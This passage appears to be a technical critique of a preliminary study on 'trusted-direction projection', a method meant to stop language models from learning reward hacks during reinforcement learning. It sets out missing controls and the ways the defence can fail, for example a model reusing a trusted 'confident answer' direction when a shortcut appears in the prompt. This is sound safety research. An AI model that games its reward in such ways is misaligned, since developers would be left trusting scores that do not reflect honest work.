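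Slower learning could produce the same delay. A residual stream in this model has 2,048 dimensions, so projecting an arbitrary gradient onto a single output direction leaves about 1/45 of its length. With plain gradient descent, the model would then be very slow to learn anything not learned in the clean run, whether or not it was a hack. An optimizer such as Adam, which rescales the gradient of each weight separately, would restore the size of the step but could move it out of the trusted subspace, unless the trainer projected again after the rescaling.

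The high true reward doesn't show that the model learned much, because the table has no row for the untrained model. If that model already scored close to 0.5, a run that learned almost nothing would score just as well after two epochs. A projection onto random directions, with the same K and the same clean warm-up, would show how much the choice of directions contributes. Deng and colleagues report no such control, and they call the work a preliminary study. They also don't compare the projection with penalties, screening, or a stronger KL penalty. All their runs used a KL coefficient of 0.001.

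### What a clean reference has to contain

Trusted-direction projection assumes that the developer has clean training data and that honest progress in reinforcement learning will use the same output directions as the clean run. Clean data is easier to get than a sound reward for the whole training set, since a few supervised steps on verified solutions may be enough. But those solutions have to be free of the hack. If some special-case the tests, the direction for doing so becomes trusted too.

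The second condition is harder to meet the further training goes beyond the clean data. For example, directions computed on short worked solutions do little to help a model learn to use a debugger. Raising K gives the model more room to learn such skills, but also more room to learn the hack.

The model can also learn a hack without leaving the subspace, because the projection restricts the output directions u but not the inputs that trigger them. Suppose one trusted direction makes the model state a final answer with confidence. Clean training would teach the model to use this direction at the end of a correct derivation, but reinforcement learning could teach it to use the same direction in response to a shortcut in the prompt. This may be how the models with K = 5 and K = 10 eventually learned the loophole, though their subspaces might instead have been large enough to contain a direction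 suited to the hack.

Deng and colleagues mention positive early results from updating the trusted directions repeatedly during training. This could keep the directions useful as the model changes, as long as each update comes from clean data. Directions taken from the reinforcement learning run itself would begin to include the hack as soon as the model started to learn it.
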